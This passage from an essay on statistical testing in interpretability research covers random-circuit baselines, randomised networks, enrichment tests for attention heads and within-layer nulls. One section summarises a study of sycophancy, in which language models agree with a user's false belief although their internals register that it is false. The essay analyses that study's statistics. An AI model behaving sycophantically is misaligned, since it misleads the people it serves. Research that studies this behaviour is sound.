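They also compared the circuits with 100 random ones. A circuit has to beat at least 96 of the 100 to show, at the 5% level, that it beats more than 90% of random circuits. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits matched the full model significantly better than random circuits that contained 90% of the model's connections. These two circuits are therefore far from arbitrary, even though they failed every strict test.

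Shi and colleagues found that removing any of the four non-compiled circuits did more damage than removing random circuits of the same size from the rest of the model. But when they used activations from an edited prompt as replacements, replacing only the indirect-object or greater-than circuit's activations did more damage than replacing the whole model's. Mixing activations from two prompts can apparently be worse than using a complete set from the wrong one. This pattern disappeared with zero ablation, so a comparison with random circuits still depends on what replaces the removed parts.

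### Randomised networks

A control inside a trained model can't show whether a result depends on what the model learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain activity related to the people's emotions, because it did not correct for the number of statistical tests. The paper similarly proposes running an entire interpretability method on networks with random weights to check whether it still finds something.

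The p-value formula stays the same, but each $T_b$ now comes from a randomised network. This tests whether the architecture, the input or the method could produce the result without any learning.

The paper demonstrates the test on probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read information from a model's activations. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing at every layer of the bidirectional model BERT, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. Of the probes for parts of speech, only those on the middle layers did significantly better than probes on the randomised copies. Much of that information is already available from the input tokens and survives random processing, so guessing was too weak a baseline.

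A fully randomised network is usually too weak a baseline for head ablations. An untrained model with GPT-2's vocabulary has a loss of around 10.8 nats on repeated random tokens whichever head one removes, so almost any damage in a trained model would look significant. The paper's alternatives include randomising a single block of the network and using a partly trained checkpoint. For induction, a Pythia checkpoint from before induction heads formed would be a fairer comparison, because it has already learned which words are common.

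Beating random networks also doesn't show that an explanation is the only one. The paper describes a network that copies its input $X$, either 0 or 1, to two nodes, $A$ and $B$, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. With everything else set to zero, a circuit with only $A$ reproduces the network perfectly, and so does a circuit with only $B$. Showing that the network uses both requires intervening on each node. Setting $A$ to 1 when $X$ is 0 changes the output, which the circuit with only $B$ can't explain, and the same change to $B$ rules out the circuit with only $A$.

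### Repeating the selection

Comparing the best heads from a long search with random heads is not quite fair, since the random heads were not selected by a search. Li and colleagues (a different Li from the one who wrote the query-key preprint) address this by repeating the search within the control.

They gave Pythia-410M prompts that contained either 50 Bs and 150 Cs or the reverse, and measured how switching between the two changed the logit difference between two arbitrary answer words. They call this change the *count effect*. They then searched the model's 384 heads for those whose removal shrinks the count effect and whose average output from one kind of prompt reproduces the effect in the other. The search selected at most 12 heads.

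In each of 99 control trials, Li and colleagues swapped the labels "more Bs" and "fewer Bs" in about half of the matched prompt pairs, chosen at random, and reran the entire search. The real labels gave a score of 2.69, which no control trial reached, so p = 0.01, the smallest value possible with 99 trials. They could run this test for only one of their four ways of ordering the symbols, the one with the Bs and Cs in random order, because the others always produce the same pair of prompts, which leaves nothing to shuffle.

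The test shows that a flexible search doesn't find such a high score when the labels are meaningless. It is less informative about the heads, because the score can't exceed the size of the count effect, and swapping labels at random almost eliminates that effect. With 96 pairs and an effect of about 3, the swapped data would typically show a difference of only about 0.3, so the control trials had almost no chance of reaching 2.69, whichever heads they selected. A better test of the heads would score the sets from the control trials on the real labels. Li and colleagues do this, but only as a diagnostic, and they don't base their p-value on it.

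Choosing heads on one task and testing them on another also prevents the search from exploiting the test data. Li and colleagues selected eight heads using only symbol prompts with yes-or-no answers. They then removed these heads while the model read 16 short reports and judged whether more of them supported one state, such as "open", than its opposite. Accuracy fell by 8.2 points from 77.2%, compared with 0.8 points when random heads from the same layers were removed. Removing eight heads selected on the reports lowered it by 15.2 points. The symbol heads matter for both tasks, but they might only help the model write "yes" or "no", which both tasks require.

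## Testing whether a known circuit is enriched among high-effect heads

After ablating every head in a model, a researcher can check whether the heads with the largest effects are the ones that earlier work identified. In Li's sweep of GPT-2 small, two of the five heads with the largest effects on induction belong to the known induction circuit. That seems like a lot for a small circuit in a model with 144 heads, but how unlikely the overlap is depends on which heads count as the circuit, how many top heads the researcher lists, and how the researcher defines a chance result.

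### The hypergeometric test

Suppose a model has $N$ heads, of which $K$ belong to a known circuit, and a researcher lists the $n$ heads with the largest effects. If the list were a random draw, the number $X$ of circuit heads on it would follow the hypergeometric distribution:

$$P(X=k) = \frac{\binom{K}{k}\binom{N-K}{n-k}}{\binom{N}{n}}.$$

The denominator is the number of possible lists of $n$ heads, and the numerator is the number of those lists with exactly $k$ circuit heads. The p-value is the probability of an overlap at least as large as the one observed.

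Li ranks heads by the effect of removing the antisymmetric part of the QK matrix, and the top five are 5.1, 4.11, 6.7, 3.0 and 8.5. Two of these five are in the known circuit, and he reports a p-value of 0.014 for that overlap.

His text names four heads of the circuit, which are 4.11 and the induction heads 5.1, 5.5 and 6.9. A random list of five heads would contain $5 \times 4/144 = 0.14$ of them on average. The probability that it contains at least two is

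$$\frac{6 \times 447{,}580 + 4 \times 9{,}730 + 140}{481{,}008{,}528} = 0.0057,$$

where the three terms in the numerator count the lists with two, three and four circuit heads.

This is less than half the reported figure. Circuits of five, six and seven heads would give 0.0093, 0.0138 and 0.0190, so Li probably counted six heads, but he doesn't name the other two. They may be 7.2 and 7.10, which *The Communication Map of a Transformer* counts as induction heads along with the three above. This could be checked against his released code. Of the p-values given here for GPT-2 small, Li reports only the 0.014, and the others are calculated from the ranks he reports.

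### Choosing the circuit and the cut-off

Head 4.11 is a previous-token head, so it shouldn't count if the question is whether *induction heads* need their antisymmetric part. Excluding it leaves only one of the top five heads in the set, and the p-value rises to 0.10. The choice of cut-off matters even more, because heads 5.5 and 6.9 rank seventh and eighth, just outside the top five.

| Heads counted as the circuit | Number in top five | p-value | Number in top eight | p-value |
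|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1, 5.5 and 6.9 | 1 | 0.10 | 3 | 0.0001 |
| These three and 4.11 | 2 | 0.0057 | 4 | 0.000004 |
| These four and two unnamed heads | 2 | 0.014 | 4 | 0.00006 |

The last row assumes that the two unnamed heads rank below eighth. In the second row, all four heads are in the top eight. There are 17,178,876 ways to choose four heads out of 144, and 70 of them use only heads from the top eight, which gives the 4 in a million.

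For the four named heads, the p-value rises and falls as the cut-off increases. It is 0.028 for the top head alone, 0.0006 for the top two, 0.0084 for the top six and 0.0003 for the top seven. Among cut-offs from 1 to 20, only 1 and 6 give a larger p-value than Li's choice of 5, so there is no sign that he chose it to make his result look strong. Switching to 8 now would bias the test towards a strong result, because the reason for choosing 8 would be that the last circuit head ranks eighth.

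In the single-author preprint *Borrowed Geometry*, Bektursun (2026) estimates how much this kind of freedom matters. Bektursun took six layers of Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, froze their weights, and scored each of the 192 heads in two ways.

1. On 95 English sentences, Bektursun measured how strongly each head attends to earlier tokens that match the current one.
2. Bektursun trained small input and output layers around the frozen ones to perform four tasks without natural language, such as copying strings of bits and adding binary numbers. Zeroing each head in turn then showed which heads each task depends on.

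Four heads were both among the 38 with the highest matching scores and among the two most damaging for at least one task. The probability that four random heads would all be in the top 38 is 0.0013. To account for other choices that could have produced a similar result, Bektursun shuffled the matching scores among the heads 10,000 times. Allowing the best of three cut-offs (30, 38 or 50 heads) raised the p-value to 0.0037. Also allowing a choice among three attention scores raised it to 0.013, which Bektursun treats as the conservative estimate.

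Even 0.013 may be too low, because the calculation covers only four of the five heads that the ablations picked out. The fifth, 28.2, ranks 114th of 192 on the matching score. Bektursun also reports a p-value of 0.006 for four successes out of five, but this does not account for the search over scores and cut-offs. By the same formula, the probability that at least four of five random heads would be in the top 50 is 0.017, and trying three scores could raise this to about 0.05. There is still some evidence for an overlap, but it is weaker than the headline figure suggests.

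### Tests that use the whole ranking

A rank-sum test avoids choosing a cut-off. The four named heads in GPT-2 small have ranks 1, 2, 7 and 8, which add up to 18. Of the 17,178,876 possible sets of four heads, only 53 have a rank sum of 18 or less, so the p-value is about 3 in a million.

With so few heads, the p-value should be calculated by counting the sets exactly. Software often uses a normal approximation instead, which gives a p-value of about 0.0005 here, roughly 150 times too large. Drawing 10,000 random sets would also be inadequate, because the smallest p-value it could give is 1/10,001.

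Another method comes from research on gene expression, where biologists often want to know whether a group of genes with a shared function is over-represented among the genes whose activity differs between, for example, patients and healthy people. *Pathway Analysis of Expression Data* describes a standard method, gene set enrichment analysis, which ranks all the genes by this difference and keeps a running sum while moving down the list. The *enrichment score* is the maximum of this sum.

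In a simple version for attention heads, the running sum goes up by $1/K$ at each circuit head and down by $1/(N-K)$ at every other head. For the four named heads, it rises by 1/4 at ranks 1, 2, 7 and 8, and falls by 1/140 elsewhere. It reaches its maximum at rank 8:

$$4 \times \tfrac{1}{4} - 4 \times \tfrac{1}{140} = 0.971.$$

A set of four heads can reach 0.971 only if all four are in the top eight. Exactly 70 sets qualify, so the p-value is again 4 in a million. The enrichment score is taken at the most favourable cut-off, and this p-value already accounts for that choice. Here the choice doesn't raise the p-value, because a set can match the observed score at another cut-off only if it also fits within the top eight.

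These very small p-values depend heavily on the small effects of heads 5.5 and 6.9, and Li gives no standard errors for individual heads. If several other heads have similar effects, a new set of random sequences might move 5.5 to rank 15. A researcher can check this by resampling the test sequences, ranking the heads each time, and reporting how much the p-value varies.

### Comparing heads only within their layer

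These calculations all treat the heads as exchangeable, meaning any four of the 144 are equally likely to have the largest effects. But the four named heads are all in layers 4, 5 and 6, and the top five are all in layers 3 to 8. If induction depends mostly on the middle layers, any set of heads from those layers would tend to show some enrichment.

A within-layer null removes this advantage by shuffling the circuit labels only among heads of the same layer. Layers 4, 5 and 6 each have one of their twelve heads in the top five, and they contain one, two and one circuit heads respectively. After a random shuffle, the probability that a layer's top-five head is a circuit head is therefore $1/12$, $2/12$ and $1/12$. The probability of at least two matches is

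$$\frac{11 + 5 + 11 + 1}{864} = \frac{28}{864} = 0.032.$$

The first three terms cover the ways to get exactly two matches, and the last covers three.

The p-value has risen from 0.0057 to 0.032, so depth explains part of the enrichment. Adding heads 7.2 and 7.10 to the circuit would leave it at 0.032, because no layer 7 head is in the top five. The top-eight p-value rises much more, from 0.000004 to between 0.0002 and 0.0006. The exact value depends on the layer of the sixth-ranked head, which Li does not name.

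The within-layer null can also be too strict. An induction head has to be in a later layer than the previous-token head whose output it uses, so a circuit's position in the network is partly a result of its function. Shuffling within layers ignores any evidence from that position. The test only shows whether circuit heads have larger effects than other heads in the same layers, which is narrower than whether they have larger effects than other heads across the model.

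*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026), a single-author preprint, used a within-layer null on much larger models. It compared the heads involved in *sycophancy*, here agreeing with a user's false belief, with the heads involved in judging whether a statement is false. Pandey scored each head by how much its average output differed between two sets of prompts, such as those with correct and incorrect user opinions. For each task, Pandey then took the top $\sqrt{N}$ of the model's $N$ heads, rounded up, so that about one head would be on both lists by chance in a model of any size.

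In Gemma-2-2B, which has 208 heads, 13 of the top 15 heads were the same for both tasks. Across twelve models from five companies, the two tasks shared between 40% and 87% of their top heads. Pandey shuffled the labels within layers 10,000 times in each of eight models, and the overlap was significant at $p < 0.0001$ in all eight.

Depth can't easily explain an overlap this large. Even if both top-15 lists for Gemma-2-2B were drawn at random from the same 40 heads, the probability of sharing at least 13 would be less than one in a million. Layers can still distort the ranking, however. In Gemma-3-27B, Pandey found scores about 100 times larger in the first layer than elsewhere. First-layer heads therefore dominated the rankings, although their outputs for the two tasks did not point in similar directions.

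A more serious problem is that random lists are a weak baseline, because a head whose output varies a lot between prompts could rank highly for almost any task. Pandey checked this with unrelated sentiment and topic tasks, and still found four to seven times the overlap expected by chance. In Gemma-2-2B, 13 of the top 15 heads were still shared when a factual question-answering task required judging correctness, but only 5 were shared when it did not. Some of the overlap therefore reflects heads that are active in many tasks, but most of it in this model appears to be related to correctness.

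Multiples of chance can also mislead when comparing models. If each list holds the top $\sqrt{N}$ of a model's $N$ heads, perfect overlap is about $\sqrt{N}$ times the overlap expected by chance, which is 14 times in a model with 208 heads and 72 times in one with 5,120. Qwen2.5-72B has 47 times the expected overlap and Gemma-2-2B has only 12 times, yet Gemma's lists have a larger fraction of their heads in common, 87% against 67%. Pandey reports the fractions for this reason.

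### What the p-value assumes about sampling

Biologists debated similar problems in the 2000s. *Analyzing gene expression data in terms of gene sets* (Goeman and Bühlmann, 2007) distinguishes two null hypotheses for testing a gene set. The *competitive* null is that genes in the set differ in expression between patient groups at most as often as genes outside it. The *self-contained* null is that no gene in the set differs between the groups. The hypergeometric test is competitive because it compares the set with everything outside it.

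For attention heads, the competitive null is that circuit heads are no more likely than other heads to have large effects. The self-contained null is that ablating the circuit heads has no effect on the task. A researcher could test the self-contained null using only the circuit heads. They would measure the loss before and after each ablation on many sequences, then randomly swap the two values within sequences. Using the same swaps for every head would preserve the correlations between heads.

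*On the influence of several factors on pathway enrichment analysis* describes earlier comparisons in which self-contained tests generally had more statistical power than competitive tests. But Goeman and Bühlmann acknowledge that the self-contained null can be uninteresting when nearly everything differs, as it may between cancerous and normal tissue. Attention heads probably have the same problem, because removing almost any head changes the loss slightly, and a test with enough text would detect that change. Competitive tests are therefore more useful for circuits, although their p-values are harder to interpret.

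The hypergeometric test models the heads as random draws from an urn, so repeating the experiment would mean drawing new heads and making the same measurements, but GPT-2 small has no other heads to draw. A researcher usually wants to know whether the result would hold on new text or in a newly trained model. Resampling the test sequences addresses the question about new text. The question about new models requires other models, with the circuit identified separately in each.

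The urn model also assumes that heads are independent. Goeman and Bühlmann report that correlations between genes can make such p-values far too small, and an example with heads shows why. Suppose 144 heads form 72 pairs, and the two heads in each pair always have nearly equal effects, so they rank next to each other. A known circuit consists of two pairs, and a researcher lists the top six heads, which are three complete pairs.

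If either circuit pair is among the top three pairs, the list contains at least two circuit heads. The probability of this happening by chance is

$$1 - \frac{\binom{69}{2}}{\binom{72}{2}} = 0.082,$$

while the hypergeometric test gives 0.0084, about ten times less. The test counts four independent heads, but only the two pairs vary independently.

Real heads are not paired so neatly, but heads in the same circuit are likely to have correlated effects. Head 5.1 relies on what head 4.11 writes, so damage to either can disrupt the same copying. If one has a large effect on induction, the other is more likely to have one too. The values 0.0057, 0.014 and even 0.032 are therefore better read as rough measures of how unusual the overlap is than as exact probabilities of a false alarm.

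### Significance and the amount of overlap

A statistically significant overlap can be very small when the sets are large. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) identified circuits for ten tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Five tasks mainly test the form of language, such as subject-verb agreement, and the other five require reasoning or knowledge, such as naming a country's capital. Each circuit was a set of connections between heads and MLP layers that recovered at least 85% of the model's performance on the task.

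Hanna and colleagues measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections they share divided by the number in at least one of them. The median overlap was only 0.11, but nearly all the overlaps were significantly larger than those expected between random sets of connections.

A calculation with round numbers shows why even a tiny excess overlap can be statistically significant here. Suppose a model has a million connections and two circuits contain 20,000 each. By chance they would share about 400, with a standard deviation of about 20. If they shared 494, the overlap would be 0.0125 instead of 0.0101, a difference with no practical importance, but the p-value would be about one in a million. An overlap of 0.11 corresponds to nearly 4,000 shared connections, ten times the number expected by chance, although 80% of each circuit is still not in the other.

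Here too, the random baseline leaves out an important part of the model's structure. All of the model's MLP layers appeared in every circuit, and most of the connections common to all the circuits ran between MLP layers. When Hanna and colleagues excluded the connections that all circuits share, the circuits shrank by at least half, but the median overlap fell only to 0.10. The MLP connections therefore don't explain most of the remaining similarity between pairs of circuits.

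Counting shared parts also gives a connection that barely matters the same weight as an essential one. As a second measure, Hanna and colleagues ran the circuit for one task on another task and recorded how much of the full model's performance it recovered. The median recovery was 0.11 between two tasks about linguistic form. Between a task about form and one requiring reasoning or knowledge, it was 0.01 or 0.05, depending on which task supplied the circuit. This measure separated the two groups of task pairs more clearly than the overlap of connections did, so two circuits can do related work without sharing many parts.

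### When the circuit comes from the same test

Goeman and Bühlmann point out that gene sets come from databases compiled without reference to the experiment. Researchers who study language models often have no such independent source. Li used repeated random sequences both to score heads for induction and to measure the induction loss. An induction head is defined as one that attends to the right token on these sequences, so it isn't very surprising that damaging its attention also harms predictions on them.

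The test is worthless if the circuit was chosen solely by the effects being tested. If a researcher defined the circuit as the five heads with the largest effects in GPT-2 small, then tested whether it was enriched among those five heads, the p-value would be 1 in 481 million even if every effect were noise.

Li's test is far from that extreme. An attention score and an ablation effect are different measurements, and he removed only the antisymmetric part of each QK matrix, so an induction head might have worked without it. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 have high induction scores but small effects, which shows that a high score does not guarantee a large effect. But because both measurements use the same sequences, the enrichment may not extend to ordinary text.

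To test that, one could keep the circuit defined on random sequences and measure the effects on repeated, rare pairs of tokens in natural text. *Borrowed Geometry* has a similar advantage because it measures attention on English sentences and ablation effects on strings of symbols. An overlap between two such different measurements is better evidence of what a head does in general, even though its p-value is larger.

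A further problem is that a task may not have a single correct circuit. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task similar to induction, in which the model sees A B C D earlier in the text and has to predict D after a second A B C. They drew the tokens from four bands based on their frequency in the training data, and added a mixed control condition. They ran an automated search three times per condition on each of five Pythia models, producing 75 circuits.

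The circuits for common and rare tokens contained different connections, and those for rare tokens were larger. Repeated searches within one frequency band also gave different circuits. But circuits found on one band generally worked on the others. In every model with more than 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Makou and colleagues conclude that the search selects one of several subgraphs that can perform the same function.

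To check that their methods could detect a difference, they also trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. The circuits for these two tasks differed in both structure and function. The negative result for common and rare tokens is therefore not simply due to insensitive tests, though differences could still exist between token positions or between features inside a component.

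If an enrichment test uses only one of these circuits, its definition of $K$ is partly arbitrary. A second search might include a different head, which can change the p-value severalfold when the list is short. Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping the connections that most runs select. For a test of heads, one could do the same and also report the range of p-values across searches. Their search removes the connections with the smallest measured effects, so testing whether the resulting circuit is enriched among high-effect heads would partly repeat the selection.

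### Predicting one head in advance

Naming a head before the ablation avoids many of these choices. Li predicted that, in three models with rotary position embedding, removing the directional part of attention would damage induction most when done in a leading previous-token head. If the head with the largest effect were equally likely to be any of the $N$ heads, it would also rank first for previous-token attention with probability $1/N$.

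The most damaging head ranked first in both Pythia models and second in Llama-3-8B, so the p-values are 1/384 (0.0026) for each Pythia model and 2/1,024 (0.0020) for Llama. Li multiplies these to get a joint probability of about $10^{-8}$. This is a sharper test than the one on GPT-2 small because it doesn't require a list of circuit heads or a cut-off for large effects. The prediction also connects different parts of the circuit, since the score measures attention to the previous token and the damage appears in copying.

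However, the calculation counts only first place in the Pythia models and accepts either of the first two places in Llama. Applying one rule to all three models still gives a small probability. If the rule was always "one of the top two", each Pythia p-value should be 2/384 and the joint probability is about $5 \times 10^{-8}$. If the rule was "the top head", the prediction failed in Llama, and the probability of at least two successes in three models is about 1 in 84,000.

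Li explains the exception for Llama by saying that its top previous-token head comes too early to feed induction. This explanation supports the prediction only if he made the exception beforehand. He writes that he predicted a priori which heads would be involved. However, the preregistered predictions he lists for the later parts of the study concern how models develop during training and respond to constraints, so they do not show whether the original prediction included this exception.

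A within-layer comparison reduces the problem. Each of the three most damaging heads has the highest previous-token score in its own layer, including the one in Llama, because the only head that scores higher is in another layer. The Pythia models have 16 heads per layer and Llama has 32, so the joint probability is

$$\frac{1}{16} \times \frac{1}{16} \times \frac{1}{32} = \frac{1}{8{,}192} \approx 0.0001.$$

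This treats the three models as independent, although the two Pythia models share their training data and most of their design. It is still better evidence than the overlap in GPT-2 small, because the same prediction held in more than one model without relying on depth.

### Enrichment without a correlation

Li also found that effects were essentially uncorrelated with previous-token scores across all the heads of these models. This is consistent with the successful predictions, because the many heads with effects near zero dominate the rank correlation, as they did in GPT-2 small.

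Suppose that in a model with 144 heads, four circuit heads take the top four places both for an attention score and for the effect of ablation. The order of the other 140 heads is unrelated. The average rank is 72.5, so the four heads are on average 70 places above it and the others are 2 places below it. The expected rank correlation is

$$\rho = \frac{4 \times 70^2 + 140 \times 2^2}{144\,(144^2-1)/12} = \frac{20{,}160}{248{,}820} = 0.08.$$

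If a score is unrelated to the heads' effects, its rank correlation with them over 144 heads has a standard deviation of about 0.08. A score that perfectly identifies the four heads that matter would therefore be hard to distinguish from an uninformative one. With 384 heads and one correctly predicted head, the expected correlation is 0.008.

In GPT-2 small, the null correlations used properties of the QK matrix as predictors, while the enrichment test used membership of the induction circuit. Circuit membership gives some information about whether a head depends on its antisymmetric part, even though the size of that part does not.

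A correlation over all heads can even have the opposite sign. Bektursun placed a single layer of Gemma 4 31B inside a system that controls a simulated robot arm and zeroed each of the layer's 32 heads. Zeroing head 26.28, one of the four heads from the overlap test, did the fourth-most damage. In a separate comparison, zeroing it cut the success rate from 63% to 10%, while zeroing a control head with a low matching score cut it to 47%. Across the whole layer, though, zeroing heads with higher matching scores tended to do less damage, so the score that helped identify head 26.28 would have been a poor guide to ranking the other 31.
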